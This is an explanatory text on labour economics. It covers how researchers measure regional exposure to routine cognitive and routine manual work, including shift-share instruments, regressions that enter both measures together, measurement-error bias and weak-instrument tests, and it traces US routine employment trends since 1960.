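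Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, calculated an average risk of automation for each of 380 American metropolitan areas. They multiplied each occupation's share of local employment by Frey and Osborne's probability that computers would take it over, then added up the results. Larger cities had lower averages, with a correlation of −0.53 between the average and the logarithm of city size. When they used a more cautious set of occupation scores, the correlation was still negative but about half as strong, at −0.26.

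Cutoffs are more common in research on routine work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States*, ranked occupations by RTI and set the cutoff so that a third of American workers in 1980 were above it. Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, used David Deming's two-question measure and set the cutoff at the 66th percentile of occupations. Their main estimate kept its sign when they used the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile instead.

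Places differ much less than occupations do, because every town has shops, schools and building sites. In Altindag and colleagues' data for 2005, the average commuting zone had 31.4 per cent of its workers in routine occupations, with a standard deviation of only 3.1 percentage points. Regional averages are even closer together. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's figures range from 26.5 per cent in the Mountain states to 31.3 per cent around the Great Lakes, although large commuting zones within California differ by as much as 10 points.

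To separate the two kinds of routine work, a researcher can apply a cutoff to each score, but the resulting groups can overlap. Sewing machine operators, for instance, might score above both cutoffs and would then be counted as both routine cognitive and routine manual workers. The shares of people in the two groups can therefore add up to more than the share who do routine work of either kind.

### Why insurers and factories score differently

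An industry's routine share is the share of its workers in routine occupations. Insurance companies have a high routine cognitive share because much of their work consists of applying written terms to standard forms, as when a clerk checks a claim against a policy. Bank tellers and payment processors also do routine cognitive work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office and administrative support occupation employment by industry, 2006*, finance and insurance employed 2.99 million office and administrative support workers, more than any other sector. Manufacturing employed 1.38 million, although its total workforce was more than twice as large.

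About half of manufacturing workers are in production jobs, and many of these jobs involve tending machines or repeating the same movements, so many factories have a high share of routine manual work. But a plant that packs biscuits has more repetitive work than a yard that builds a few ships a year, and a single figure for manufacturing would miss much of the variation between factories.

Industry measures also assume that a workplace has the same mix of jobs as its industry has nationally. A car maker's head office may contain no machine operators, but a researcher who knows only that its staff work in the car industry will give its town a high routine manual score. The year of the data also matters, because the mix of jobs changes over time. Office and administrative support jobs numbered 23.1 million in 2006 and 18.5 million in May 2023, when they were 12.2 per cent of all jobs, according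 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024).

When a measure combines routine cognitive and routine manual work, insurers and factories can both score above average. Using Deming's measure, Altindag and colleagues estimate that the routine shares of insurance and banking in 1990 were about 40 percentage points above the average industry's, and that of knitting mills was about 24 points above it. Crop farming, coal mining and construction were all at least 25 points below the average.

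### Robots and computers

Unlike routine shares, which describe work that machines might take over, some measures count the machines. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used data from the International Federation of Robotics, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that users can reprogram for several purposes. This definition includes welding, painting, assembly and packaging robots but excludes looms, cranes and conveyor belts, which have a single purpose or need an operator. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s.

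Car makers use 38 per cent of the robots, and electronics firms another 15 per cent. To measure robot adoption in each industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo took the increase in robots per thousand workers and subtracted the increase that would have occurred if the number of robots had grown in proportion to output. If an industry goes from 2 robots per thousand workers to 10 while its output grows by half, output growth accounts for 1 of the 8 added robots per thousand workers, so the adjusted increase is 7. A town with 30 per cent of its workers in this industry, and the rest in industries without robots, has an exposure of 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 robots per thousand workers.

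This measure of exposure is a prediction, because nobody counted the robots in each town. Acemoglu and Restrepo could check it only indirectly, by showing that towns with higher exposure had more of the specialist firms that install and program robots. About 30 per cent of the robots had no recorded industry, so the two economists assigned them to industries in the same proportions as the rest. The American data also had no breakdown by industry before 2004.

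Robots do routine manual work, but robot adoption is a poor measure of how far that work has been automated. A bottling line with dedicated machinery may need hardly any workers and contain no robots. Across 19 industries, the correlation between robot adoption and the share of routine tasks was −0.01, and across the 13 manufacturing industries it was −0.24. With so few industries, neither figure differs reliably from zero. The lack of a clear relationship is probably partly because the routine measure includes clerical work, which robots do not do. Clothing factories also have plenty of routine manual work, but they bought few robots. An index of the tasks robots can perform matched robot adoption much more closely.

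Routine cognitive work has no equivalent of the robot count, because software does not come in comparable units. Researchers can instead use spending on computers and software, or the value of the computers and software that firms own. But an engineering firm buys computers to make its designers more productive, and a factory buys software to run its machines, so high spending doesn't show that an industry has automated its clerical work. Computing prices also fall, so a firm can spend the same amount each year and get far more computing for it.

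Computers and robots did not spread through the same industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a correlation of −0.17 between robot adoption and growth in information technology capital across all industries, and 0.23 within manufacturing. Controlling for one technology therefore does not adequately control for the other.

Researchers can use patents to measure exposure to many technologies at once. In *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort about 190,000 groups of related patents, filed between 2012 and 2021, into 40 technologies. They then scored how close each patent's text was in meaning to the official descriptions of industries and occupations. Manual occupations and manufacturing industries were closer to tangible technologies, such as 3D printing and embedded systems, while cognitive occupations and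 most service industries were closer to intangible ones, such as payment systems and digital services.

This supports the idea that the two kinds of work are exposed to different technologies, at least in the past decade. But a patent can resemble a job description either because the invention replaces the worker or because the worker uses it, and Prytkova and colleagues deliberately built the scores without distinguishing the two. Managers and professionals were nearly as exposed as clerks and machine operators, so a high score on this measure does not indicate routine work.

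### Predicting a town's exposure from its old industries

A town's current routine share can mislead researchers about how routine work affects what happens next. Suppose a growing bank moves its back office to a town in 2003. The town will have more clerks in 2005, and it may later gain shops and restaurants because the bank's staff spend money there. A researcher comparing towns could mistake the bank's effect for an effect of routine work. In small towns the share is also inaccurate, because it comes from a survey of few people.

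Economists often deal with such problems by using an instrument, a variable that predicts exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. A shift-share instrument predicts a town's exposure from its past mix of industries. It takes four steps to build and use one:

1. Record each industry's share of the town's employment in an early year, such as 1990.
2. For each industry, calculate the share of its workers in routine occupations, counting only workers outside the town's own state.
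3. Multiply the two numbers for each industry and add up the results.
4. Across all towns, estimate how well this predicted share accounts for the actual routine share in a later year, and use only the predicted part to explain the outcome.

The first three steps amount to the formula

Z_c = Σ_i E_ic · R_i,−s(c)

where E_ic is industry i's share of employment in town c, and R_i,−s(c) is the industry's routine share in every state except the town's own. The next table works this out for Alder, with invented figures and a separate instrument for each kind of routine work.

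| Industry | Share of Alder's jobs, 1990 | Routine cognitive share in other states | Contribution | Routine manual share in other states | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 40% | 45% | 18.0 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Metal goods | 20% | 15% | 3.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Insurance | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Schools and hospitals | 30% | 20% | 6.0 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 33.0% | | 16.0% |

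The predicted routine cognitive share is 33 per cent, compared with an actual share of 40 per cent in the earlier example. The instrument leaves out the difference, which might be due to a bank like the one above or to errors in the survey.

Suppose the country has 500,000 insurance workers, of whom 310,000, or 62 per cent, are in routine cognitive occupations. Alder's state has 100,000 of the insurance workers, and 70,000 of them are in those occupations. Leaving out the state lowers the national figure to 240,000 out of 400,000, or 60 per cent. If something peculiar to the state's economy makes its insurers unusually clerical, it no longer affects Alder's prediction. Acemoglu and Restrepo went further in their study of robots by using the spread of robots in five European countries instead of in the United States, together with American industry shares from 1970.

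Leaving out a state does not remove the effects of events that hit an industry everywhere. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, hit banks in every state, so towns with many bank clerks suffered for a reason unrelated to software. Altindag and colleagues state that their version requires a town's 1990 industries to affect later outcomes only through its routine occupations, after controlling for state and other local conditions. They call this a demanding restriction, since old industries also shape a town's education, suppliers and long-run decline.

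Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, describe two ways to justify such an instrument. The first relies on the shifts, which are the national figures for each industry. If a lottery gave subsidies to some industries and not others, towns would receive high or low average subsidies by chance, even if the towns differed in other ways. This approach requires many industries, because the results of a few draws could be correlated with something else by chance.

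The second relies on the shares, meaning the town's industry mix. The researcher assumes that towns with more or less of each industry would otherwise have followed parallel paths. This assumption fails if any other shock reaches towns through the same industries, as the financial crisis did.

Routine shares fit the lottery argument badly because an industry's routine share is a lasting feature of how it works. Insurers' reliance on clerical work, for example, did not arise by chance. The spread of robots in Europe comes closer to an outside event, but it involves only 19 industries, and car makers dominate. Researchers studying routine work therefore depend heavily on the parallel-paths argument, so it matters which industries supply most of the comparison. In Altindag and colleagues' instrument, insurance alone accounts for 16 per cent of the total weight, and ten industries account for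 just over half.

When researchers use separate instruments for the two kinds of routine work, the main threat to the cognitive instrument is changes in finance, while the main threat to the manual one is import competition. If a researcher builds the manual instrument from manufacturing industries alone, the industry shares no longer add up to one. Borusyak and colleagues warn that such an instrument varies with the sum of the shares. Unless the researcher controlled for the size of manufacturing, the instrument would partly measure how industrial a town is, regardless of what its factories do.

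### One label for different places

In Autor, Dorn and Hanson's map of routine employment in 1990, the places with the highest shares include factory cities such as Detroit and Cleveland, and centers of banking, insurance and office work such as New York, Dallas and Los Angeles. The table compares the quarter of commuting zones with the highest routine shares with the average, and with the quarter most exposed to Chinese imports. Figures are percentages of the working-age population, and the clerical group includes retail sales.

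| | All commuting zones | Most routine quarter | Quarter most exposed to imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clerical jobs | 14.1 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Routine production jobs | 7.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |

The most routine places had more production and clerical jobs than average, while the places most exposed to imports had many more production jobs and slightly fewer clerical ones. Autor and colleagues found almost no correlation between the merged routine share and import exposure (−0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007), and concluded that researchers could separate the effects of technology from those of trade. Judging from the table, this holds for the merged share partly because its production and clerical parts offset each other. Studies that measure routine production work alone therefore need to account for imports.

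The merged share can also measure different things at different times. In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and found that the effect of technology seemed to shift from factory production towards information processing outside manufacturing.

Altindag and colleagues also call their measure a routine employment share and put the cutoff near the top third, but theirs describes a different set of places. Across the 722 commuting zones in 2005, their measure had a correlation of 0.708 with the share of workers in routine cognitive occupations and −0.294 with the share in routine manual occupations. The square of 0.708 is about 0.5, so the measure and the routine cognitive share have about half their variation in common. Places that score high on it therefore tend to have more office work and somewhat less routine manual work.

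One likely reason for the negative correlation is that a person with an office job in a town is not available for a factory job there. This can make the correlation negative across towns even when the two scores rise together across occupations. The wording of Deming's two questions does not explain the correlation, since neither question singles out office work.

The O*NET manual score also overlaps with other physical work, so farming, mining and construction areas may rate as routine manual, even though these industries have the lowest routine shares on Deming's measure. If so, the −0.294 reflects a contrast between office towns and the countryside as well as between office towns and factory towns.

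## How a regression sets the two measures against each other

American towns with a lot of routine cognitive work tend to have less routine manual work, so comparing towns by one kind also partly compares them by the other. A horse-race regression includes both measures at once and is meant to separate the two. It works better when the measures are more accurate and vary more independently of each other.

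### The joint equation

For places, the equation is

ΔY_c = α + β_C · C_c + β_M · M_c + γ · X_c + ε_c

ΔY_c is the change in an outcome, such as employment, in commuting zone c. C_c and M_c are the percentages of its workers in routine cognitive and routine manual occupations at the start of the period. X_c is the set of control variables, and γ is their coefficients. α is a constant, and ε_c is everything the equation leaves out.

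β_C compares towns that have the same routine manual share and the same controls but differ by one percentage point in their routine cognitive share. If the outcome is percentage growth in employment, a β_C of −2 means that employment grew by two percentage points less, on average, in the town with more routine cognitive work. β_M makes the same comparison for routine manual work, with the routine cognitive share held fixed. Neither coefficient measures the effect of routine work unless the towns would otherwise have fared alike.

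The choice of controls changes what the coefficients mean. Altindag and colleagues compare towns within the same state and control for unemployment, education, age, the foreign-born share, the share of jobs in manufacturing and the share of women in manufacturing. With these controls, β_M is estimated by comparing towns that have the same share of jobs in manufacturing but different amounts of routine manual work, rather than by comparing factory towns with other towns. This removes some of the influence of import competition, but also much of the variation in routine manual work.

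Studies of occupations can use the same equation, with occupations in place of towns and non-routine manual work among the controls.

### Why one measure at a time is not a horse race

Many studies run one regression with the cognitive measure and another with the manual measure, then compare the coefficients. But a regression that includes only the manual measure shows how towns with more routine manual work fared, whatever else was different about them. Barrett, Huille and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the association between blood pressure variability and cardiovascular disease*, set out the algebra for two correlated predictors. Applied to routine work, it gives the manual measure, entered alone, a coefficient of

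β_M + β_C · Cov(C, M) / Var(M)

Suppose that both true measures have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5, that the cognitive effect is −2 and that the manual effect is zero. A regression on the manual measure alone then gives a coefficient of 0 + (−2 × 0.5), or −1, and a regression on the cognitive measure alone gives −2. Someone comparing the two regressions would conclude that both kinds of routine work led to job losses, when only cognitive work did. Entering both measures in one regression recovers the true values of −2 and 0, because it estimates the manual effect using only the part of the manual measure that the cognitive measure cannot predict.

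If the correlation were −0.5, the manual measure entered alone would get a coefficient of +1, and routine manual work would seem to create jobs. Leaving out the cognitive measure probably also distorted the manual coefficient in one of Altindag and colleagues' regressions, which predicted the number of industries active in a town. The coefficient on routine manual work was −4.17 when it was entered alone. It shrank to −1.59 and was no longer statistically significant when routine cognitive work was added.

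In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, Aaronson and Phelan (2020) estimate a separate regression for each kind of task, so neither the routine cognitive estimate nor the routine manual one controls for the other kind of routine work. The resulting bias is probably small, since the two shares had a correlation of only about 0.2 across occupations in their earlier data. If one kind had no effect, its estimate would reflect only about a fifth of the other's effect.

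Interpersonal work, such as looking after children, is a bigger problem. Among the lowest-paid occupations, its share correlated at −0.84 with the combined routine share. If employment depended only on interpersonal work, with an effect of +1 per standard deviation, a regression on the routine share alone would give a coefficient of −0.84.

### How noise in one measure creates a false effect of the other

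Entering both measures recovers the truth only if both are accurate. The reliability of a measure is the part of its variance that reflects real differences. If the cognitive measure in the example has a reliability of 0.6, its true variance is still 1 but its observed variance is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Random error leaves the covariances unchanged, at −2 between the cognitive measure and the outcome, −1 between the manual measure and the outcome, and 0.5 between the two measures. The joint estimates are then

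cognitive: (−2 × 1 − 0.5 × −1) / (1.67 × 1 − 0.5²) = −1.5 / 1.42 = −1.06

manual: (−1 × 1.67 − 0.5 × −2) / (1.67 × 1 − 0.5²) = −0.67 / 1.42 = −0.47

Routine manual work now seems to reduce employment, although its true effect is zero. The regression compares towns with the same measured amount of routine cognitive work, but these towns still differ in their true amounts. Those with more routine manual work tend to have more routine cognitive work than the measure shows, so they lose more jobs, and the regression attributes the extra losses to manual work. The next table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities.

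| Reliability of the cognitive measure | Cognitive coefficient | Manual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −1.06 | −0.47 |
| 0.4 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.84 |

At a reliability of 0.4, the two estimated effects are equal, and below that the manual measure, which has no true effect, has the larger coefficient. Measurement error also lowers the correlation between the measures, from 0.5 to 0.39 at a reliability of 0.6, which makes them look easier to separate than they are. If the true correlation were −0.5, the regression would give the manual measure a false effect of +0.47.

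*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) gives the general formula, which shows that measurement error shrinks a variable's coefficient more when a correlated variable is added to the regression. The coefficient on the noisy cognitive measure would be 60 per cent of its true value if the measure were entered alone, but it is only 53 per cent in the joint regression. The error also biases the coefficient on the other variable. In an example about heart disease, *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows that error in a measure of stress pushes the coefficient on coffee towards the value it would have if coffee were entered alone.

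A reliability of 0.6 is not too low for routine cognitive work. If two measures are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals their reliability, and no pair of routine cognitive measures in Mihaylov and Tijdens's comparison had a correlation above 0.57. The routine manual measures correlated more strongly with each other, so when a regression includes both kinds of work, a result in favour of routine cognitive work is more convincing than an equally strong one in favour of routine manual work.

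Larger samples make the false effects more convincing. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. When they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, ice-cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship.

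In another of their calculations, with 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a test designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them 76 per cent of the time. More data reduce the estimate's random error but not its bias. The false-positive rate usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that includes most of the correlations between rival measures of routine work.

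Westfall and Yarkoni also criticise inferring that two measures capture different things because both are significant in the same regression. Suppose there is only one kind of routine work, with an effect of −2, and the "cognitive" and "manual" scores are two noisy measures of it, each with a reliability of 0.6 and unrelated errors. A regression that includes both scores gives each a coefficient of −0.75. In a large sample, both would be highly significant even though they measure the same thing.

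A coefficient that barely changes when the second measure is added is also weak evidence. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, warn that this may happen because the added variable poorly measures what it represents. If finger dexterity is a poor measure of routine manual work, for example, adding it could leave the coefficient on routine cognitive work almost unchanged.

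The errors in the two measures may also be correlated. *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023) describes such correlation as likely when predictions for several pollutants rely on the same inputs. The O*NET composites have a similar weakness, because each includes a question about repetition. People who rate every kind of repetition highly raise both scores, which makes even the direction of the bias harder to predict.

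### Shares, units and cutoffs

Aaronson and Phelan's six task shares add up to one, so an occupation with a larger routine cognitive share must have a smaller share of some other task. A regression with a constant therefore cannot include all six shares, and it estimates the effect of each included share relative to the one left out.

Suppose employment grows by half a per cent for each percentage point of interpersonal work and no other task matters. If the regression leaves out the interpersonal share, routine cognitive and routine manual work both get a coefficient of −0.5, because more of either means less interpersonal work. If it leaves out non-routine physical work instead, both coefficients are zero. The two regressions fit the data equally well. The difference between the cognitive and manual coefficients is zero in both, so it is a safer basis for comparison than either coefficient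 alone.

Employment shares also add up to one. With the routine manual share held fixed, a town with a larger share of clerks has a smaller share of workers in all other jobs combined, including teachers, janitors and farmworkers, so β_C compares clerks with this mixture. Outcomes can add up to one as well. When Altindag and colleagues used the shares of establishments in four size classes as outcomes, the four coefficients had to sum to about zero, so a rise in one class's share required a fall in others.

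Coefficients also depend on units. Suppose β_C is −2 and β_M is −1 per percentage point, and the standard deviation is 2 points for routine cognitive shares and 5 points for routine manual shares. Routine cognitive work then matters more per percentage point, but routine manual work matters more per standard deviation (−5 against −4). The per-point comparison suits a question about one more worker of each kind, while the standard-deviation comparison suits a question about which kind accounts for more of the difference between towns.

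Standardising a noisy score changes the comparison again. In the earlier example, error inflated the spread of the cognitive measure, so standardising would change its coefficient from −1.06 to −1.37. The manual coefficient would stay at −0.47.

The cutoff for counting an occupation as routine also affects the units of the exposure measure. When Altindag and colleagues raised the cutoff for their merged measure from the 66th to the 90th percentile of occupations, their main coefficient roughly doubled, from 27.8 to 57.3. With a single instrument, the estimated effect of exposure is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on exposure. The instrument's effect on the outcome was about 26 in both cases, but a one-point rise in the instrument raised the share above the 66th-percentile cutoff by 0.94 points and the share above the 90th by only 0.46. The larger coefficient therefore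 doesn't show that the most routine occupations matter twice as much, and using the same percentile for cognitive and manual work doesn't make their coefficients comparable.

If some occupations are above both the cognitive and manual cutoffs, a researcher can avoid counting their workers twice by using three separate shares: workers in occupations above only the cognitive cutoff, above only the manual cutoff, and above both.

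### Testing whether the two effects differ

When only one coefficient is statistically significant, researchers often conclude that that kind of routine work matters and the other does not. Gelman (2005) points out in *the difference* that the difference between a significant and a non-significant estimate may not itself be significant. Wheeler (2025), in *the difference between models drive time vs fatality edition*, gives an example with estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The first is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13), but they differ by only 0.2.

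The proper test divides the difference by its own standard error:

t = (b_C − b_M) / √[Var(b_C) + Var(b_M) − 2 · Cov(b_C, b_M)]

b_C and b_M are the estimates of β_C and β_M. If their covariance is zero, as Wheeler assumes, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28, and t is only 0.7. In a joint regression the covariance is usually not zero. If the two measures tend to rise together, their effects are hard to separate, and when the estimate for one is too high, the estimate for the other tends to be too low.

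In Wheeler's example, if the two measures had a correlation of 0.5 and well-behaved errors, the covariance between the two coefficient estimates would be −0.02 and the standard error of their difference would rise to 0.35. With a correlation of −0.5, that standard error would fall to 0.20. If a paper omits the covariance, readers can still work out a range for the standard error of the difference, because it must lie between the difference and the sum of the two coefficients' standard errors.

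A simple rearrangement gives the test directly:

β_C · C + β_M · M = β_M · (C + M) + (β_C − β_M) · C

If the regression includes the merged share C + M along with C, the coefficient on C is the difference between the two effects, and standard software reports its standard error. A regression with only the merged share assumes that this difference is zero, so the equality test checks whether merging the two kinds loses information about the outcome.

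A correlation between the measures also makes each estimate less precise. A correlation of 0.5 widens the standard errors by only 15 per cent, but a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles them. At 0.9, if the two measures have equal variances, the standard error of the difference between the effects is more than four times that of their sum. A study could then show clearly that routine work predicts job losses without showing which kind is responsible. Failing to reject equality in such a study is weak evidence that the two effects are equal. Any bias from noisy measures also affects the test. In the table above, it would find no difference at a reliability of 0.4, although the true effects are −2 and 0.

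### Two exposures and two instruments

When researchers think that both exposures are related to other causes of the outcome, they need at least two instruments. With predicted routine cognitive and routine manual shares as the instruments, Z_C and Z_M, the first stage consists of two equations:

C = a + p · Z_C + q · Z_M + controls + error

M = b + r · Z_C + s · Z_M + controls + error

Each instrument appears in both equations. The method works only if the instruments can move one exposure while the other stays fixed, which requires that p · s differ from q · r. Suppose p = 0.6, q = −0.4, r = −0.3 and s = 0.2. Apart from constants and controls, predicted manual exposure is then always −0.5 times predicted cognitive exposure. The instruments can distinguish office towns from factory towns, but they cannot predict different amounts of office work for towns with the same predicted amount of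 factory work. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (2026) describes another failure, in which every valid instrument moves the first exposure and none moves the others.

The usual check on an instrument is the first-stage F statistic, which is high when the instruments predict the exposure well. *A weak instrument F-test in linear IV models with multiple endogenous variables* (Sanderson and Windmeijer, 2016) shows that the F statistics for both exposures can be high even when the two effects cannot be separated, as in the example. Its conditional F statistic tests whether the instruments still predict what is left of one exposure after removing the part that moves with the predicted value of the other.

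Altindag and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to estimate the two effects together. In one set of regressions, the Kleibergen–Paap statistic, another measure of instrument strength, was 110.0 for routine cognitive work alone and 56.7 for routine manual work alone, but 12.6 for the two together. The conditional F statistics for the joint regression were 28.7 and 27.7. These numbers suggest that the instruments move the two exposures separately, but they do not establish how large the remaining bias could be. Sanderson and Windmeijer's method for relating the conditional F statistic to bias needs at least four instruments for two exposures and assumes that errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whereas Altindag and colleagues have two instruments and allow errors to be correlated within states.

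In *A Robust Test for Weak Instruments for 2SLS with Multiple Endogenous Regressors*, Lewis and Mertens (2025) write that they know of no theoretical justification for using the Kleibergen–Paap statistic to judge instrument strength when there are several exposures. Their own test calculates a critical value for each application, which allows for correlated errors and for cases with exactly as many instruments as exposures. When they applied it to estimates of the effects of government spending, it regularly led to different conclusions from the older test.

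Separate regressions do not test the two measures against each other, even when they use instruments. In an appendix, Altindag and colleagues enter each measure alone and get coefficients of 50.3 for routine cognitive work and −27.8 for routine manual work. Multiplying each by its first-stage coefficient (0.522 and −0.945) gives about 26.3 both times, as would happen if both regressions used the same instrument. In that case, the opposite signs reflect only the instrument's opposite relationships with the two exposures and provide no separate evidence on how each kind of work affects the outcome.

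Instruments can correct for noise if their own errors are unrelated to those in the exposure. A shift-share instrument helps with errors in a town's survey data, but it has the same mistakes as the exposure if they come from the occupation scores used to build both. If O*NET wrongly rates cleaners as routine, both the actual and the predicted shares will include them. Jerzak and Jessee also show that instruments over-correct when the scores are standardised. In the earlier example, the instrumented estimate of the cognitive effect would be −2.58, when the true effect is −2.

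Altindag and colleagues base their exposures on O*NET but their instruments on the older DOT, which makes shared scoring errors less likely. But the DOT scores they use are labeled "routine" and "manual". In Autor and Dorn's index, "routine" combines routine cognitive and routine manual work, while "manual" measures non-routine manual work. If these are the same scores, neither instrument isolates the kind of work it is meant to. The conditional F statistics would not reveal this problem, because they test only whether the instruments predict the two exposures separately.

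All these methods work best when an exposure has the same effect everywhere. Suppose software eliminated many clerical jobs in large cities but few in small ones. A single β_C would fit neither group, and the error could bias β_M if routine manual work also varied with city size. In *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021) show that estimates of one treatment's effect can include the effects of other treatments in this way. They found little such bias when they reanalysed Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes, but the bias can be large where treatment effects vary with the chance of receiving a treatment.

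Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, derive two conditions for instruments. With predicted manual exposure held fixed, higher predicted cognitive exposure must not, on average, go with lower actual cognitive exposure in any town, and it must not raise or lower the town's actual manual exposure. The same must hold with cognitive and manual exposure swapped.

### What a convincing horse race would report

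A convincing study would report the separate and joint estimates together, per percentage point and per standard deviation, with the correlation between the two measures after controls. It would also test whether the two coefficients are equal and report their covariance. Altindag and colleagues report neither with their joint estimates. A study that used instruments would also report all four first-stage coefficients, the conditional statistics and a test suited to the error structure. In either case, the analysis would be repeated with occupation scores from a different source, such as hand-sorted task statements.

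The study should also show how unreliable a measure would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose a researcher estimates the coefficients from the earlier example, −1.06 and −0.47, without knowing how much error the cognitive measure contains. The researcher can assume a reliability, subtract the implied error variance from the measure's observed variance and recalculate both coefficients. An assumed reliability of 0.8 gives −1.38 for routine cognitive work and −0.31 for routine manual work. At 0.6 the manual effect disappears, and at 0.5 it is positive (0.29). The estimates therefore support the claim that routine manual work reduces employment only if the cognitive measure's reliability is above 0.6, and the correlations between existing measures give little reason to assume that it is.

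## Employment and wages since 1960

In the 2003 study that distinguished the two kinds of routine work, Autor and colleagues also ran regressions that used the spread of computers to explain changes in routine work, instead of using the two kinds together to explain changes in employment. Each kind of work has its own regression as an outcome, so random noise in one score cannot create a false effect for the other.

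### Computers and routine work, 1960 to 1998

The regressions cover 140 industries. Autor and colleagues gave each occupation its 1977 score from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), converted the scores to percentiles of the 1960 distribution and averaged them over each industry's workers. Because the occupation scores stay fixed, an industry's average changes only when its mix of occupations does. For each kind of task and each decade, they estimated

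ΔT_i = α + φ · ΔC_i + ε_i

where ΔT_i is the change in industry i's average score and ΔC_i is the growth between 1984 and 1997 in the share of its workers who used a computer, both expressed per decade. The table gives the estimates of φ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Period | Routine cognitive | Routine manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | −3.9 (4.5) | 4.2 (3.5) |
| 1970–80 | −11.0 (5.4) | −6.6 (4.8) |
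| 1980–90 | −13.9 (5.7) | −5.9 (5.6) |
| 1990–98 | −17.6 (5.5) | −24.7 (5.8) |

The last row means that if computer use grew by 10 percentage points more per decade in one industry than in another, its routine cognitive score fell by about 1.8 percentiles more and its routine manual score by about 2.5 more. Computer use in the average industry grew by 19 points per decade, enough to account for nearly all of the fall in routine cognitive work within industries in the 1990s and more than all of the fall in routine manual work. The first row serves as a check because few workplaces had computers in the 1960s. In that decade, the industries that later adopted computers fastest were not yet losing either kind of routine work unusually fast.

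The estimates are too imprecise to show that computers began to displace routine cognitive work in the 1970s and routine manual work only in the 1990s, even though those are the decades when each estimate first becomes statistically significant. The gap between the two estimates is 4.4 in the 1970s (with a standard error of 7.3), 8.0 in the 1980s (8.0) and 7.2 in the 1990s (8.0). These standard errors assume that the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. For any of the gaps to be significant, the correlation would need to be about 0.75 or more.

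In a second set of regressions, Autor and colleagues replaced computer use with each industry's investment in computers per worker, taken from the national accounts for 1960 to 1998. The results for the two kinds of routine work were even more similar. Doubling this investment went with a fall of about 0.6 percentiles per decade in both the routine cognitive and routine manual scores. But when they replaced their single DOT ratings with composites of several ratings, the routine cognitive result was significant only in the 1990s. The link between computers and routine cognitive work in the 1970s and 1980s therefore depends partly on the choice of rating.

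### Counting jobs instead of scoring tasks

In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) sorted workers into four groups, using the US government's monthly household survey from 1976 to 2012. Sales and office jobs count as routine cognitive, and production, transport, construction and repair jobs as routine manual. The division separates clerks from machine operators, but it is crude. It counts truck drivers as routine manual, for example, although the 2003 paper used truck driving as an example of non-routine work.

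The next table shows each group as a percentage of the population aged 16 to 75. The share in routine manual work peaked before 1980, and the share in routine cognitive work peaked in the 1990s.

| | Peak | Early 2007 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | 20.2 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 18.2 | 17.1 | 14.8 |

Routine manual employment fell by 40 per cent from its peak, with about two-thirds of the fall before 2007. Routine cognitive employment grew through the 1980s, then began to fall in the early 1990s. It fell by 19 per cent in all, with about two-thirds of the fall after early 2007. Part of its earlier growth came from new occupation codes in 1983, which reclassified some non-routine cognitive jobs as routine.

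These counts contradict the DOT scores for the 1980s. The scores show routine cognitive work falling by 3.5 percentiles in that decade and routine manual work by only 1.5, whereas the counts show routine manual jobs disappearing while office and sales jobs were still growing. The different denominators can explain some of this, since the scores are averages over people in work and the counts are shares of the population. The larger reason is probably that the labels "routine cognitive" and "routine manual" cover different jobs in the two measures.

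The DOT's routine manual score is based on finger dexterity, so it falls when either typing or assembly work declines. Its routine cognitive score also covers many factory jobs. In *Trade and Establishments*, Kim, Park and Raymond (2022) applied the same ratings to manufacturing plants and gave mechanics, electricians and machine operators as examples of routine cognitive occupations. A decline in factory work can therefore appear in the DOT scores as a decline in routine cognitive work. The counts are a better guide to the timing of changes for clerks and operators.

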